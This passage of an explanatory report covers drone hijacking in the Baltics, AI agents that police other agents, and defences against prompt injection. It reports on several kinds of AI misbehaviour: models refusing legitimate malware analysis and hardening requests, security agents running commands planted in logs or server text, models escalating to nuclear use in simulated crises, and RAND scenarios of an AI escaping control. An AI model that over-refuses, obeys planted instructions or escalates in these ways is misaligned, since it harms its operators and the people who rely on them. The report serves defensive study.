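So far the Baltic record supports the optimists. The incidents have led to many alerts, several shoot-downs and the fall of a government, but no military retaliation, and Russia had not carried out its threats by the end of November. However, no diverted drone has yet killed anyone, largely through luck, so it is unclear whether this restraint would survive deaths. In late May one of Russia's own drones hit a block of flats in Romania and wounded two people, according to C4ISRNET, and a stray Ukrainian drone could easily do the same.

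### Proposed remedies

Several proposals aim to help states find out more quickly what happened. The Atlantic Council's *How Russia exploits drone incursions in the Baltics* (2026) recommends rapid attribution mechanisms, monitoring of electronic interference and better detection of low-flying aircraft, all developed with Ukraine's help. Kohv wants the Baltic states, Finland, Poland and NATO to integrate their air surveillance. According to Hyndle-Hussein and colleagues, Lithuania had already decided in 2025 to spend €500 million by 2030 on detecting threats in its airspace, particularly at low altitude.

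Speed matters because Mash published its map only a day after the March crashes. Lithuania is already working with Ukraine on the first crash, and Ukraine says its expert groups are helping to examine each case, according to Reform.news' *Ukraine Apologises to Baltic States for “Unintentional Incidents” Involving Drones*. Estonia's State Prosecutor's Office is leading the investigation there, RBC-Ukraine reports. The office's findings may be more convincing abroad than Ukraine's, since Ukraine has an obvious interest in blaming Russia. Publishing the position logs would help most, but it might also show Russia how well its interference works.

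Governments could also give each other notice of drone launches. Stezhensky says in *Kyiv apologizes as stray drones test allies’ patience and air defense systems* that Ukraine has warned partners in advance in some cases. An Estonian opposition politician has complained that Ukraine gives no notice when it launches drones in Estonia's direction. Both could be right if the warnings are selective. A warning gives the neighbour time to clear its airspace and prepare its jets, but it can leak, and Russia would cite any regular arrangement as proof that the Baltic states were taking part in the attacks. A general warning that drones may stray during the night would reveal less than a list of routes and targets.

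The defender is often better placed to give warning, because it knows where its false signals are strongest and which way they push a drone. Russia is unlikely to warn Latvia, but two neighbours on better terms could agree to warn each other before either installs such a system near their border.

Defenders could also choose safe areas in advance, such as a stretch of sea or empty land on their own side of the border, and try to bring diverted machines down there. Lima's maker says Ukraine already does something similar. Defenders would need to guess the machine's target fairly accurately, which will often be possible around a port that the enemy attacks every week, but much less often around a large city with hundreds of possible targets. Where they cannot predict where an armed drone will land, shooting it down over their own territory may cost more, but it keeps the danger, and the argument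 about who caused it, within the countries already at war.

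## What happens when AI systems police other AI systems

A company may have only minutes to respond to an AI agent that has entered its network, whereas Latvian and Estonian officials had days to decide how to answer a stray drone. In tests that Tracebit ran before its work on refusals, the top models took a critical action within 14 minutes on average. *Webinar* (Brucato, 2026) reports that ten models made 951 attack runs on a practice cloud account. In 95.9 per cent of the runs that led to a compromise, a decoy raised the alarm first, giving a median warning of eight minutes.

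A person who gets that warning has to notice it, work out what is happening and cut the intruder off. Eight minutes is the median, so about half of the warnings left less time. In Tracebit's later study, from October, 41 of the 71 runs without added traps reached an objective within five minutes. The two studies measured different things, so they don't show how fast attackers are improving, but in both there was little time to wake an engineer.

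Defenders have begun to let software respond without waiting for a person. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes organisations adopting AI agents that sort alarms and respond "at machine speed". Quincy Castro, security chief at the software company Chainguard, told Tracebit that its traps give "our own defensive agents" more chances to act first.

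Some companies have less reason to hurry. Tracebit acknowledges a finding by the security company Mandiant that most intrusions in 2025 still came from familiar human and organisational failures, not from AI. Fixing those failures doesn't require an agent that can act alone.

### Most seizures would be mistakes

Suppose AI agents open 10,000 sessions on a company's systems, and 10 of those sessions are hostile. A detector catches 99 per cent of the hostile agents and wrongly flags 0.5 per cent of the harmless ones, and a policing agent takes over every agent the detector flags. The policing agent seizes about 10 hostile agents and about 50 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Roughly five in six seizures are mistakes, even though the detector classifies more than 99 per cent of all sessions correctly.

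The result depends heavily on how many of the agents are hostile.

| Hostile sessions in 10,000 | Hostile agents seized | Harmless agents seized | Share of seizures that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50 | 98% |
| 10 | 10 | 50 | 83% |
| 100 | 99 | 50 | 33% |
| 1,000 | 990 | 45 | 4% |

Let *p* be the share of sessions that are hostile, *d* the share of hostile agents that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless agents that it flags. The share of seizures that are mistakes is *f*(1 − *p*) / [*f*(1 − *p*) + *dp*]. With this detector, mistakes outnumber correct seizures when fewer than about 50 sessions in 10,000 are hostile.

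Catching the last 1 per cent of hostile agents would barely change the result. Reducing false alarms from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent would help much more, but with 10 hostile sessions about half of the seizures would still be mistakes. The company could also require two detectors to agree before it seizes an agent. If their errors were independent, the original 50 mistaken seizures would fall to less than one. But real errors overlap, because a maintenance agent doing an unusual job may look suspicious to both.

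Another remedy is to judge only agents that have already done something suspicious. Mantis, for example, is a trap that waits until a visitor breaks into a decoy. The share of hostile agents among visitors that break in should be far higher than 10 in 10,000. But harmless agents sometimes take the bait too, as one did in Ghifiardi's experiments.

The harm from a mistake depends on how the policing agent responds. If it blocks a harmless agent, the owner loses some time and can ask the company running the policing agent to lift the block. If it takes over the harmless agent, that agent carries out the company's commands with whatever access its owner gave it, perhaps to a customer's files or bank account. Once a confidential file has been read, the company can't undo that, and it may have broken the law.

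When there are five mistakes for every correct seizure, a response is worthwhile only if stopping one hostile agent does more good than the five mistakes do harm. Blocking could easily pass that test if the hostile agent was about to steal a customer database and each mistake delayed somebody by fifteen minutes. Takeover is harder to justify because blocking would already have ended the session, so the company has to weigh what takeover adds, such as information about the attacker, against the extra harm to five innocent owners.

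A company may also struggle to learn from its mistakes, because stopping a harmless agent early may look just like preventing an attack. *BlueSTAR* (2026), which describes an autonomous defender for computer networks, points out that acting early can be disruptive, while the benefit is invisible if the attack never happens.

### Errors inside the defender's own network

AI defenders can do damage even when they have found a real intruder. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) reports experiments that set AI attackers against AI defenders on practice networks. Some defenders found traces of earlier break-ins, including data-wiping malware and unauthorised administrator accounts. They consistently cleaned these up in one scenario, but in the other, several noted the traces and did not replace the passwords involved.

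The defenders also created new weaknesses. Some of their security scripts left passwords in readable files. Others locked the defenders out of their own machines or set firewall rules that allowed traffic through the openings the attacker was using. The researchers had the same model write the reports on these experiments from the raw logs, so the reports may have missed some errors.

A policing agent may also refuse to do its job. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) found that models refused 34.3 per cent of legitimate requests to analyse malware and 43.8 per cent of requests to secure a system, and that telling a model it had authorisation could make refusals more likely. Hugging Face also met refusals when it investigated the intrusion by OpenAI's agents. When a model refuses a person's request, the person can rephrase it or do the work by hand. A policing agent that refuses might leave the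 system exposed and report the task as complete, although this is a prediction, because the study tested requests from people.

In *BlueSTAR*, the defending software can cut off an attacker's access by itself, but when a threat has no safe automatic repair, it must hand the problem to a person, along with enough information to finish the job. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) cites similar advice from the researchers Knack and Burke, who found that agents can contain threats quickly but need explicit authorisation for irreversible actions. This division of labour fits the speed problem fairly well, because software can use the eight minutes to contain the attack before a person spends an hour on the repair.

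### Why a policing agent is a target

A policing agent has to read material that suspected intruders have written, because much of the evidence is in their files, messages and traffic. It also needs broad permissions to close connections, cancel passwords and shut down machines. An attacker who can influence the agent through that evidence may be able to use those permissions against the company. Defenders exploit the same weakness when they plant text for attacking agents to read.

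In *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning (2025) tested whether hostile text from a server could hijack a security agent developed by Mayoral-Vilches's own company, Alias Robotics. The text hijacked the unprotected agent in 128 of 140 attempts (91.4 per cent), taking about 20 seconds on average. After the researchers added several layers of defence, all 140 attempts failed. They call this protection fragile because each new model capability could open a way around it. The tests also used attacks the researchers already knew, which are easier to stop than an attacker who adapts.

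That agent's job was to look for weaknesses in other systems. *LogJack* (Shah, 2026) tested agents whose job is closer to policing: investigating faults in their owner's cloud systems. Eight models read activity logs containing planted commands, in 160 trials each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never ran a planted command exactly as written, while Llama 3.3 70B did so in 86.2 per cent of trials.

Models that recognised an attack did not always respond safely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 spotted the injection in 115 of its 160 trials, but in 31 trials it ran another command that Shah classed as dangerous. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised one planted command as suspicious, removed the obviously malicious part and ran the rest.

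Some models ran dangerous commands even without an attacker. When the logs contained only ordinary errors and repair notes, Llama did so in 22 of 50 trials and Claude Opus 4.6 in 9 of 50. A policing agent that behaved like this could damage the network while investigating a false alarm.

Shah intercepted every command, so the tests did no harm. Simple text matching determined which commands counted as dangerous, so some may be misclassified. Real agents may also have narrower permissions. When Shah told the models to report problems without fixing them, Llama still ran planted commands in 30 per cent of trials, but no other model did so in more than 2 per cent. The models also stopped running dangerous commands on harmless logs. But an agent that only reports problems leaves the response to a person, who may act too slowly.

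### When two automated defenders meet

Imagine a supplier's agent logs in to a customer's network at an unusual hour. The customer's policing agent flags the visit and probes the supplier's system to find out who sent the agent. The supplier's own policing agent treats the probe as an intrusion and tries to take over the agent that made it. The customer's agent now has evidence of a real attack and responds more forcefully, while each company's records show that the other started the conflict.

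If each response in such an exchange is *k* times as strong as the action that provoked it, the *n*th response is *k*ⁿ times as strong as the original action. The exchange fades if *k* is below 1 and grows if *k* is above 1.

Two pricing programs got into a loop of this kind on Amazon in 2011. One bookseller's program priced a biology book slightly below a rival's copy, and the rival's program priced its copy about 27 per cent above the first seller's. Each rule made some commercial sense by itself, but together they kept raising the price until the book cost more than $23 million.

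Blocking tends to keep a loop between defenders from growing, because the other side sees only a closed connection, while probes and takeovers give it evidence of an attack. The full loop is still conjecture, but researchers or companies have observed several of its parts.

| Part of the loop | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A harmless agent sets off a defence | Observed in a small experiment by Ghifiardi |
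| A company under attack cannot tell who runs the attacking agents | Happened to Hugging Face in July 2026 |
| Hostile text makes a security agent run harmful commands | Observed in controlled tests by Shah and by Mayoral-Vilches and Rynning |
| Two automated defenders respond to each other with growing force | Conjecture; no public case appears to exist |

*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* finds few mechanisms to prevent escalation when agents repeatedly adapt to one another, which makes the conjecture worth taking seriously.

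### Language models in simulated crises

The closest experiments on escalation between AI agents are simulated crises between states. Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had eight copies of the same language model each run an invented country for 14 turns. On each turn a country could choose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. The researchers tested five models, all now obsolete, in three scenarios and ran each combination ten times.

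All five models escalated at the start, and none significantly de-escalated over the course of a simulation. They tended to build up their armed forces even when nobody had attacked. Escalation sometimes jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers could not reliably predict when. A few runs ended in nuclear strikes, although GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 never launched one.

The way escalation was scored affects how alarming these results look. A peaceful step took 2 points off a country's score, while a non-violent hostile act added 12, so a country needed six peaceful steps to cancel one such act. The researchers also calculated scores in two other ways. They gave the countries goals that could conflict, and they presented the work as a proof of concept, not as a forecast of how real systems would behave.

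*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) used newer models and a more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action that did not have to match it. The 30 possible actions ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. All-out nuclear war was rare. No model ever chose any of the eight available actions that involved some concession, even when it was losing. Nuclear threats and strikes led the opponent to de-escalate only a quarter of the time.

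Deadlines seemed to change behaviour sharply. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight games with a deadline. It used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the time limit may not be the only cause. A company that tests a policing agent without a time limit could miss how it behaves when it has only minutes to act.

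The simulation also included accidents, which occasionally replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive action. Only that player knew the escalation was unintended. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games. Twice, GPT-5.2 chose an already extreme action and an accident escalated it to all-out nuclear war.

In one game Claude reasoned that both sides "may be misreading defensive preparations as offensive first-strike positioning" and de-escalated. In another it recognised that the two sides were in a dangerous spiral but escalated anyway. Recognising an injection was similarly not enough to stop it in Shah's tests.

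In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) object that such games reveal how language models behave rather than how people would behave in a nuclear crisis. They plausibly attribute the escalation to the texts that models learn from. Published writing on nuclear strategy is mostly about threats and resolve, and governments publicly exaggerate their willingness to use nuclear weapons to make their threats credible. Models learn from these texts but rarely from the more cautious private discussions.

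The first objection matters less here, since a model's behaviour is what a company needs to know about before putting it in charge of a defence. The explanation matters more, because a model that learned about computer security from different texts might escalate either less or more in that setting.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of decisions in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, with less dramatic results. They put 151 scenarios to eight models, varied the country and wording, and asked every question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 per cent of its answers. The models recommended nuclear threats more often, in 8 to 22 per cent of answers depending on the model.

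Repetition could explain part of the gap between 2 per cent and Payne's 95 per cent. Payne's games averaged about 16 turns, which gives two players about 32 decisions. If each decision had an independent 2 per cent chance of leading to nuclear use, about 48 per cent of games would include it. The rest of the gap must have other causes, such as the pressure in Payne's storylines, the different models or the way one side's escalation provokes the other's.

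The answers were also inconsistent. Models gave the same answer all five times to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. A policing agent that was similarly inconsistent might block one intruder and later take over an identical one, so a single successful test would provide little evidence of how it will behave.

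Jensen and colleagues used single multiple-choice questions that left out sensible options, such as asking for more information, and had no human answers for comparison. Language may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English. According to Jensen and colleagues, that study found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese.

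These experiments show that a model's restraint in one setting is weak evidence of restraint in another, though none of them tested network defenders, whose options are much milder. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) concludes that no current method can verify that an advanced model will avoid catastrophic escalation in military use.

### The case for AI defenders

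Waiting for a person to respond is also risky. If an attacker needs five minutes to reach protected data and the engineer on call needs twenty to respond, the theft succeeds. Tracebit cites an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute in which unattended agents completed a 32-step attack that would have taken a human an estimated 20 hours. Defenders could once use those hours to investigate, but if an attack lasts only minutes, they have little choice except to automate at least the first response.

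People also make bad decisions when they have time. Almost two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI's staff saw no need to stop agents that were scanning the company's research network. Software with a simple rule to suspend any agent that scans the wrong network might have prevented the attack. It would also have interrupted some harmless tests, but that seems a minor drawback.

Companies can limit the dangers by restricting what the software may do. *Explainable Autonomous Cyber Defense using Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* proposes a system in which two opposing agents debate actions from a permitted set, and a score determines whether the software acts or a person decides. If that set excludes taking over another system, bad reasoning should not lead to a takeover, provided that software outside the model enforces the limit.

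The case for a more aggressive AI defender is strongest when the alternatives are terrible. In a November 2025 paper for the research organisation RAND, Vermeer considered how governments might respond if an AI system escaped human control and spread across the internet. The Vox article *How to kill a rogue AI* (2026) lists the options as sending another AI after the rogue one, shutting down large parts of the internet, or detonating a nuclear weapon in space to disable electronics with an electromagnetic pulse.

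Vermeer describes two kinds of AI tool for fighting a rogue AI system. "Digital vermin" would be self-modifying programs that spread through networks and compete with the rogue system for computing power. A "hunter/killer" AI would seek out the rogue system and destroy it. Either would be more targeted than shutting down the internet, which would disrupt essential services and probably not work completely. But Vermeer considers both tools speculative. They might escape control themselves or fail against a sophisticated opponent.

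Welchia, a 2003 worm that removed another worm, suggests that the worry about controlling defensive systems is reasonable. Nobody could recall it, even though it lacked the ability to modify itself that digital vermin would have.

A government would also have to know what it was fighting. In RAND's *Infinite Potential* exercises, participants acted as senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. A key need was to establish who or what was behind the attack, because the international response depended on it.

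A hunter/killer AI would also have to distinguish the rogue system from every ordinary agent on the internet. Suppose 1,000 copies of the rogue were running among 10 million other agents. A detector as accurate as the one in the earlier example would flag 990 of the copies, along with about 50,000 harmless agents. Governments might accept that many wrongful shutdowns in a catastrophe. But the detector would also miss ten copies, and if those could replicate, the hunt would have to start again.

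## How to build agents that resist being commandeered

Anyone who takes over a machine exploits a weakness in it, so operators of legitimate drones and AI agents want to remove such weaknesses. A machine should obey its rightful operator, ignore commands from everyone else, and do something safe when it cannot tell them apart. A drone that ignored all commands would be impossible to hijack but useless, and one that obeyed only its pilot could still fall on a crowd if it lost the signal.

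Engineers have known for decades how to build a command link that rejects commands from impostors, but nobody has an equally reliable method for AI agents, which receive their operator's instructions and strangers' text in the same stream.

### Commands a drone can check

The handset and the drone share a secret key, a long random number, to authenticate commands. The handset uses the key to compute a short code for each command and sends it with the command. The drone repeats the calculation and ignores the command if the codes differ. An attacker who knows the whole design still cannot compute the right code without the key. If the code is 64 bits long, a billion random guesses have about 1 chance in 18 billion of success.

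The code alone does not stop an attacker from recording a genuine order to land and sending it again later, so each command also needs a number that never repeats. The drone can then reject any command it has already received. Each drone should also have its own key. Otherwise, anyone who captures one drone and extracts the key can command the whole fleet.

Authentication proves only that the sender holds the key. A thief with a stolen handset, or malicious software on the ground station, can send commands that pass authentication. The calculation takes almost no computing power, but operators have to store keys safely, replace lost ones and cancel stolen ones. Authentication also can't get a command through jamming. Fibre-optic drones avoid jamming by receiving commands through a cable.

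### Checking the position

Even a drone with a perfectly protected command link will go off course if it relies on false satellite signals. Such interference is common around the Baltic. Lithuania's representative at an international aviation meeting in October 2025 reported hundreds of cases a week, about 20 times as many as in 2024, according to Grey Dynamics' *Russian Jamming and Spoofing Threatens the Baltics*.

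The drone can check its satellite position against sensors that do not use satellites. Inertial sensors are hard to falsify from a distance, but their errors grow during the flight. Kyiv Post gives the drift for weapons as about 2 kilometres in every 100. At that rate, the inertial position of a drone that has flown 10 kilometres could be off by 200 metres, so it cannot rule out a false shift of that size. A slow deception can stay within that margin undetected, much as the researchers' detector missed the opening phase of the Texas yacht test.

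A system that matches camera images of the ground to a stored map does not build up errors in this way, but it may fail in fog, in darkness or over open sea. Radio beacons on the ground are another option. Grey Dynamics reports that the Swedish Maritime Administration switched on the first of ten beacons in December 2025, on the island of Öland. It also reports that industry groups are developing navigation signals from satellites in low orbits.

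If two sensors disagree, the drone can detect an error but not which sensor is wrong. A third sensor allows a majority vote, provided that no two share a weakness. Engineers also have to keep the sensors' data separate in the software, which the makers of the Texas team's helicopter had not done.

### What Galileo's signature covers

On 24 July 2025 the EU began a free service that lets receivers check that part of the signal from Galileo, its satellite navigation system, is authentic. Galileo is the first such system to offer this protection in its open service worldwide, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication adds another layer of protection*.

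Each Galileo satellite broadcasts a navigation message that describes its orbit and clock. Under the new service, OSNMA, the message also carries a code computed with a secret key, which Galileo broadcasts a little later. The receiver confirms that this key is genuine using a public key it downloaded in advance, then checks the code with the revealed key. A forger cannot produce a valid code in time because the key stays secret until the code has gone out. When it starts up, the receiver also needs a trusted clock accurate to within five minutes. Otherwise, an attacker could pass off an old message and its revealed key as current.

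The receiver holds no secrets, so an enemy who captures a drone and takes it apart gains no key for deceiving other receivers.

But a position also depends on how long each signal took to arrive, and an error of a millionth of a second changes the computed distance to a satellite by 300 metres. OSNMA authenticates the message but not its timing. According to *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026), a paper on simulating Galileo's next authentication service, an attacker who retransmits genuine messages with false timing can pass the check and still falsify the receiver's position. The European GNSS Service Centre says the codes make the signals difficult to replay, but a determined state may still find the attack worthwhile.

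The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) says that OSNMA does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming. The European Union's *Galileo Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA) Service Definition Document (SDD)* (2025) restricts the service to uses that do not affect human safety, unless a certified system complements it. A drone maker should therefore not rely on OSNMA alone to keep an aircraft away from people.

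OSNMA also covers only Galileo so far, although the EU plans to add authentication for American GPS navigation data. Many receivers combine the two systems, so designers have to decide what a drone should do if authenticated Galileo data and unauthenticated GPS data conflict. Road transport has adopted OSNMA faster than aviation. Since December 2025, newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to carry a driving-time recorder that can use OSNMA. The European GNSS Service Centre still lists drone navigation as an emerging possibility.

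Galileo is testing another service to close the timing gap. It encrypts the part of one signal that receivers use to measure distance, and a server sends users scrambled copies of that part over the internet. A receiver can unscramble the copies only after Galileo reveals the keys, and it then compares them with the signal it picked up. Tests began in December 2025, and the programme planned to encrypt the signal on all but three satellites by the end of 2026, according to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway*. A drone on a long flight may have to load the copies beforehand, and it would detect a false signal only after a delay.

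When a check fails, the drone can no longer rely on its position reading, so it has about as much information as a jammed drone. This is much better than following a false position, but the drone still needs a fallback behaviour.

### When the drone loses its link or its position

Jamming a link is usually easier than imitating it, so an attacker can often trigger a drone's lost-link behaviour at will. Designers should choose a behaviour they could accept even if an enemy decided when it happened.

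| Behaviour | Suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fly home | A drone that still has a trustworthy position | False signals can lead it elsewhere; it may reveal where the pilot is |
| Hover | A short interruption | The battery runs out |
| Land at once | Empty ground | It may land on a road, or beside whoever jammed it |
| Continue the programmed route | A flight that would be more dangerous to interrupt | Nobody can call it back |

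Flying home is risky when the drone's position is also in doubt, as in the Iranian engineer's unproved account of the RQ-170's capture. A safer rule is to fly home only if the position passes its checks, and otherwise to hover or descend using sensors that do not depend on satellites. The operator should set the details before each flight, since an immediate landing that would be harmless over a field may kill people on a motorway.

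A drone should also require full authentication when its link returns. If it accepted the first strong signal after an interruption, an attacker could jam the pilot and then take the pilot's place.

### How researchers measure an AI agent's resistance

An operator can authenticate a message to an AI agent just as a pilot can authenticate one to a drone. But once the text reaches the model, whether the model acts on it depends on its training rather than on a secret key. The model also can't discard everything strangers wrote, because reading such material is often its job. For example, the operator may want the agent to follow the instructions in a repair manual.

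*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the two main measures. The *attack success rate* is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the attacker's task. *Usefulness under attack*, which the paper calls utility, is the share in which it completes its user's task. If an agent completes the user's task in 70 of 100 attacked runs and the attacker's in 5, it scores 70 per cent for usefulness and 5 per cent for attack success. An agent that refuses all work has a perfect attack success rate of zero, so that rate means little without the usefulness score. The paper also measures usefulness when nobody is attacking.

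Developers use four main kinds of defence, often together.

| Defence | What it guarantees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Train the model to rank its sources of instruction | Nothing for certain; attacks succeed less often | The model may become less useful |
| Filter what the agent reads | Nothing for certain; the filter removes planted text that it recognises | Another program must read everything; some harmless text is lost |
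| Fix the plan before the agent reads untrusted text | Planted text cannot add steps to the plan | The agent cannot change course when it learns something new |
| Narrow the agent's permissions | The agent cannot do what outside software forbids | Engineering work; more tasks need a person |

### Training and filtering

A model that ranks its sources of instructions puts its developer's rules first, then the instructions of the company that deploys it, then the user's. Web pages, files and anything else its tools return come last. Developers train the model on many examples in which these sources conflict, until it usually follows the higher-ranked one.

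OpenAI's recent models resist attacks by users better than attacks by outsiders. In a direct injection, a user tries to override higher-ranking instructions, while an indirect injection arrives in material the agent reads. TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of indirect ones in August 2026. The scores in *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) imply failure rates of 0.01 and 2.87 per cent for the later GPT-6 Sol. If the tests stayed the same, the direct failure rate fell by four-fifths and the indirect rate by only about a quarter. The indirect rate matters more here, because someone who commandeers another person's agent is usually an outsider.

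Training can also reduce a model's usefulness. In *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) let small models make mistakes under attack, had a stronger model explain why the correct action was better, and trained the small models on the explanations. They tested the trained models on AgentDojo, a widely used set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks.

| Model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Ordinary tasks completed before | Ordinary tasks completed after |
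|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.6% | 1.3% | 28% | 37% |
| Qwen3 8B | 17.0% | 1.1% | 61% | 52% |

Llama became both safer and more useful, while Qwen became much safer but less useful. Llama's original 7.6 per cent makes it look safer than it was, because a model that completes only 28 per cent of its own tasks will often fail at the attacker's task too.

The explanations in the training seem to matter because they teach the model to reason before it acts. When the researchers made the trained Qwen model act without reasoning first, the attack success rate rose from 1.1 to 14.3 per cent.

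A filter such as *PromptArmor* leaves the model unchanged. In its tests, also on AgentDojo, attackers achieved 54.5 per cent of their goals against an unprotected agent running on GPT-4.1. With any of three newer models as the filter, they achieved less than 0.5 per cent. The agent's usefulness under attack rose from 64 per cent to between 69 and 76 per cent, because the filter removed the planted text and the agent could continue its task.

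Older filters were much worse. One wrongly flagged 28 per cent of clean items and cut usefulness under attack to 30 per cent, while another missed almost half of the planted texts. The newer filters wrongly flagged between 0.07 and 0.56 per cent of clean items. At the higher rate, a filter would wrongly flag five or six items a day for an agent that reads 1,000 clean ones, and these could include an email the user needs.

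### Fixed plans and narrow permissions

In a plan-first design, the agent decides on its steps before it reads anything untrusted. If a user asks it to pay the latest invoice, it plans to open the invoice, copy the amount and account number, and make the payment. Text hidden in the invoice cannot add a step that emails the customer list to a stranger, because the software carries out only the planned steps.

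The hidden text can still change what goes into those steps. If the invoice gives a false account number, the agent may follow its plan and still pay a thief. The operator needs another rule to prevent that, such as allowing payments only to approved suppliers. Related designs restrict where information from each source may go.

A fixed plan suits routine payments better than an open-ended investigation, because an agent looking for a fault has to read each result before choosing its next step. A comparison by He and colleagues left out designs that fix the plan in advance, including one called CaMeL, because a fair test needs tasks in which both safety and success depend on untrusted material. On ordinary tests, these designs could therefore look safer or more useful than they would be in such work.

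Narrow permissions protect against false data as well as planted instructions. If software outside the model refuses every payment above $500, the model can't make one, whatever text it reads. An instruction to the model, such as the one in the LogJack tests to only report problems, gives no such guarantee. A developer who wants an agent only to report should give it no way to change anything.

Permissions can also limit what an agent leaks, because it can leak a private file only if it can read the file and has some way to send information out. Cross notes that through EchoLeak, a flaw in the office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, attackers could use planted text to extract data without the user doing anything. An agent that reads strangers' emails is safer if it cannot open confidential files, or if a person approves everything it sends outside the company.

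These controls take work. Wang and colleagues say that defences built around the model often need substantial engineering and may not transfer well between settings. People who have to approve every action may start approving requests without reading them, which is a reason to reserve approval for actions that are costly or hard to reverse.

### Fixed attacks and attackers who revise

Many early results came from fixed attacks, which researchers wrote before the test and never changed. An attacker revises an adaptive attack after each failure, so it is a better model of a determined opponent. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* recounts how Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences with adaptive attacks in 2025. Attack success rates rose from almost zero to over 90 per cent.

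He and colleagues found a smaller rise when they tested seven defences on a small Qwen model. The most successful fixed attack on each defence worked 21.7 per cent of the time on average, and the most successful adaptive attack 41.8 per cent. Some of that gap may arise because the researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases but the adaptive ones on 40 that they had selected as vulnerable. They used fewer cases for the adaptive attacks because those take a lot of computation.

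One paper argues that older defences fail because they check whether a text looks like an injection, and an attacker can always reword it. The paper's method trains the model to check whether its next action follows from the user's task, which the attacker cannot change. Six adaptive attacks succeeded on average 2.9 per cent of the time against one model and 3.8 per cent against another, and none reached 10 per cent. The idea is promising, but the researchers who designed the defence also ran the attacks, and outsiders may do better, as they did against earlier defences.

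Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern. An earlier trained defence on Llama stopped 99 per cent of fixed attacks but let through more than 60 per cent of those from an attacker that learned from its failures. Their own model let through less than 20 per cent of these adaptive attacks. The fixed and adaptive tests used different sets of tasks, so the size of the increase is uncertain, but the earlier defence clearly failed against the adaptive attacker.

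Leading companies' models have improved since 2025, though their published figures come from tests that differ in difficulty.

| Model and setting | Attempts allowed | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan test | 1 / 10 / 100 | 4.7% / 33.6% / 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, limited coding environment | 200 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 1 / 200 | 17.8% / 78.6% |
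| Claude Opus 4.8, later Gray Swan test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5, same test as Opus 4.8 | 15 | 2.0% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, agent-swarm study | 150 / 320 | 13% / 34% |

The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 figures come from a later Decoder article. VentureBeat reported the Opus 4.6 figures from Anthropic's system card, where the developer publishes its safety tests. Additional safeguards cut the 78.6 per cent figure to 57.1 per cent. Both settings used the same model, Opus 4.6, so an agent's working environment can matter as much as its training.

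Opus 5 also resisted every attack in 129 web-browsing scenarios, though a sample of that size cannot rule out a true failure rate of about 2 per cent. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, published in September, says the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every injection test it reports. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

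Human attackers were still beating every leading model early in the year. Gray Swan, a security company, invited the public to attack 13 models, and 464 people made more than 272,000 attempts. Some attacks succeeded against every model, according to Dziemian (2026), in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know*. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes helped write the full study (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). By autumn, less than 1 per cent of attacks carried over from that competition succeeded against recent Gemini models and some Claude models.

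The agent-swarm study, which Google DeepMind published in November, suggests that this near-perfect score partly reflected the limits of the attackers. A group of cooperating AI agents attacked each model in 100 scenarios, making up to 320 attempts at each. When weaker Gemini models attacked Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted in all 100 scenarios over the first 150 attempts. When the attackers were also Argon, it resisted in 87 scenarios over the first 150 attempts and in 66 over all 320. Three downloadable Chinese models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.3 and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, each resisted in only one scenario.

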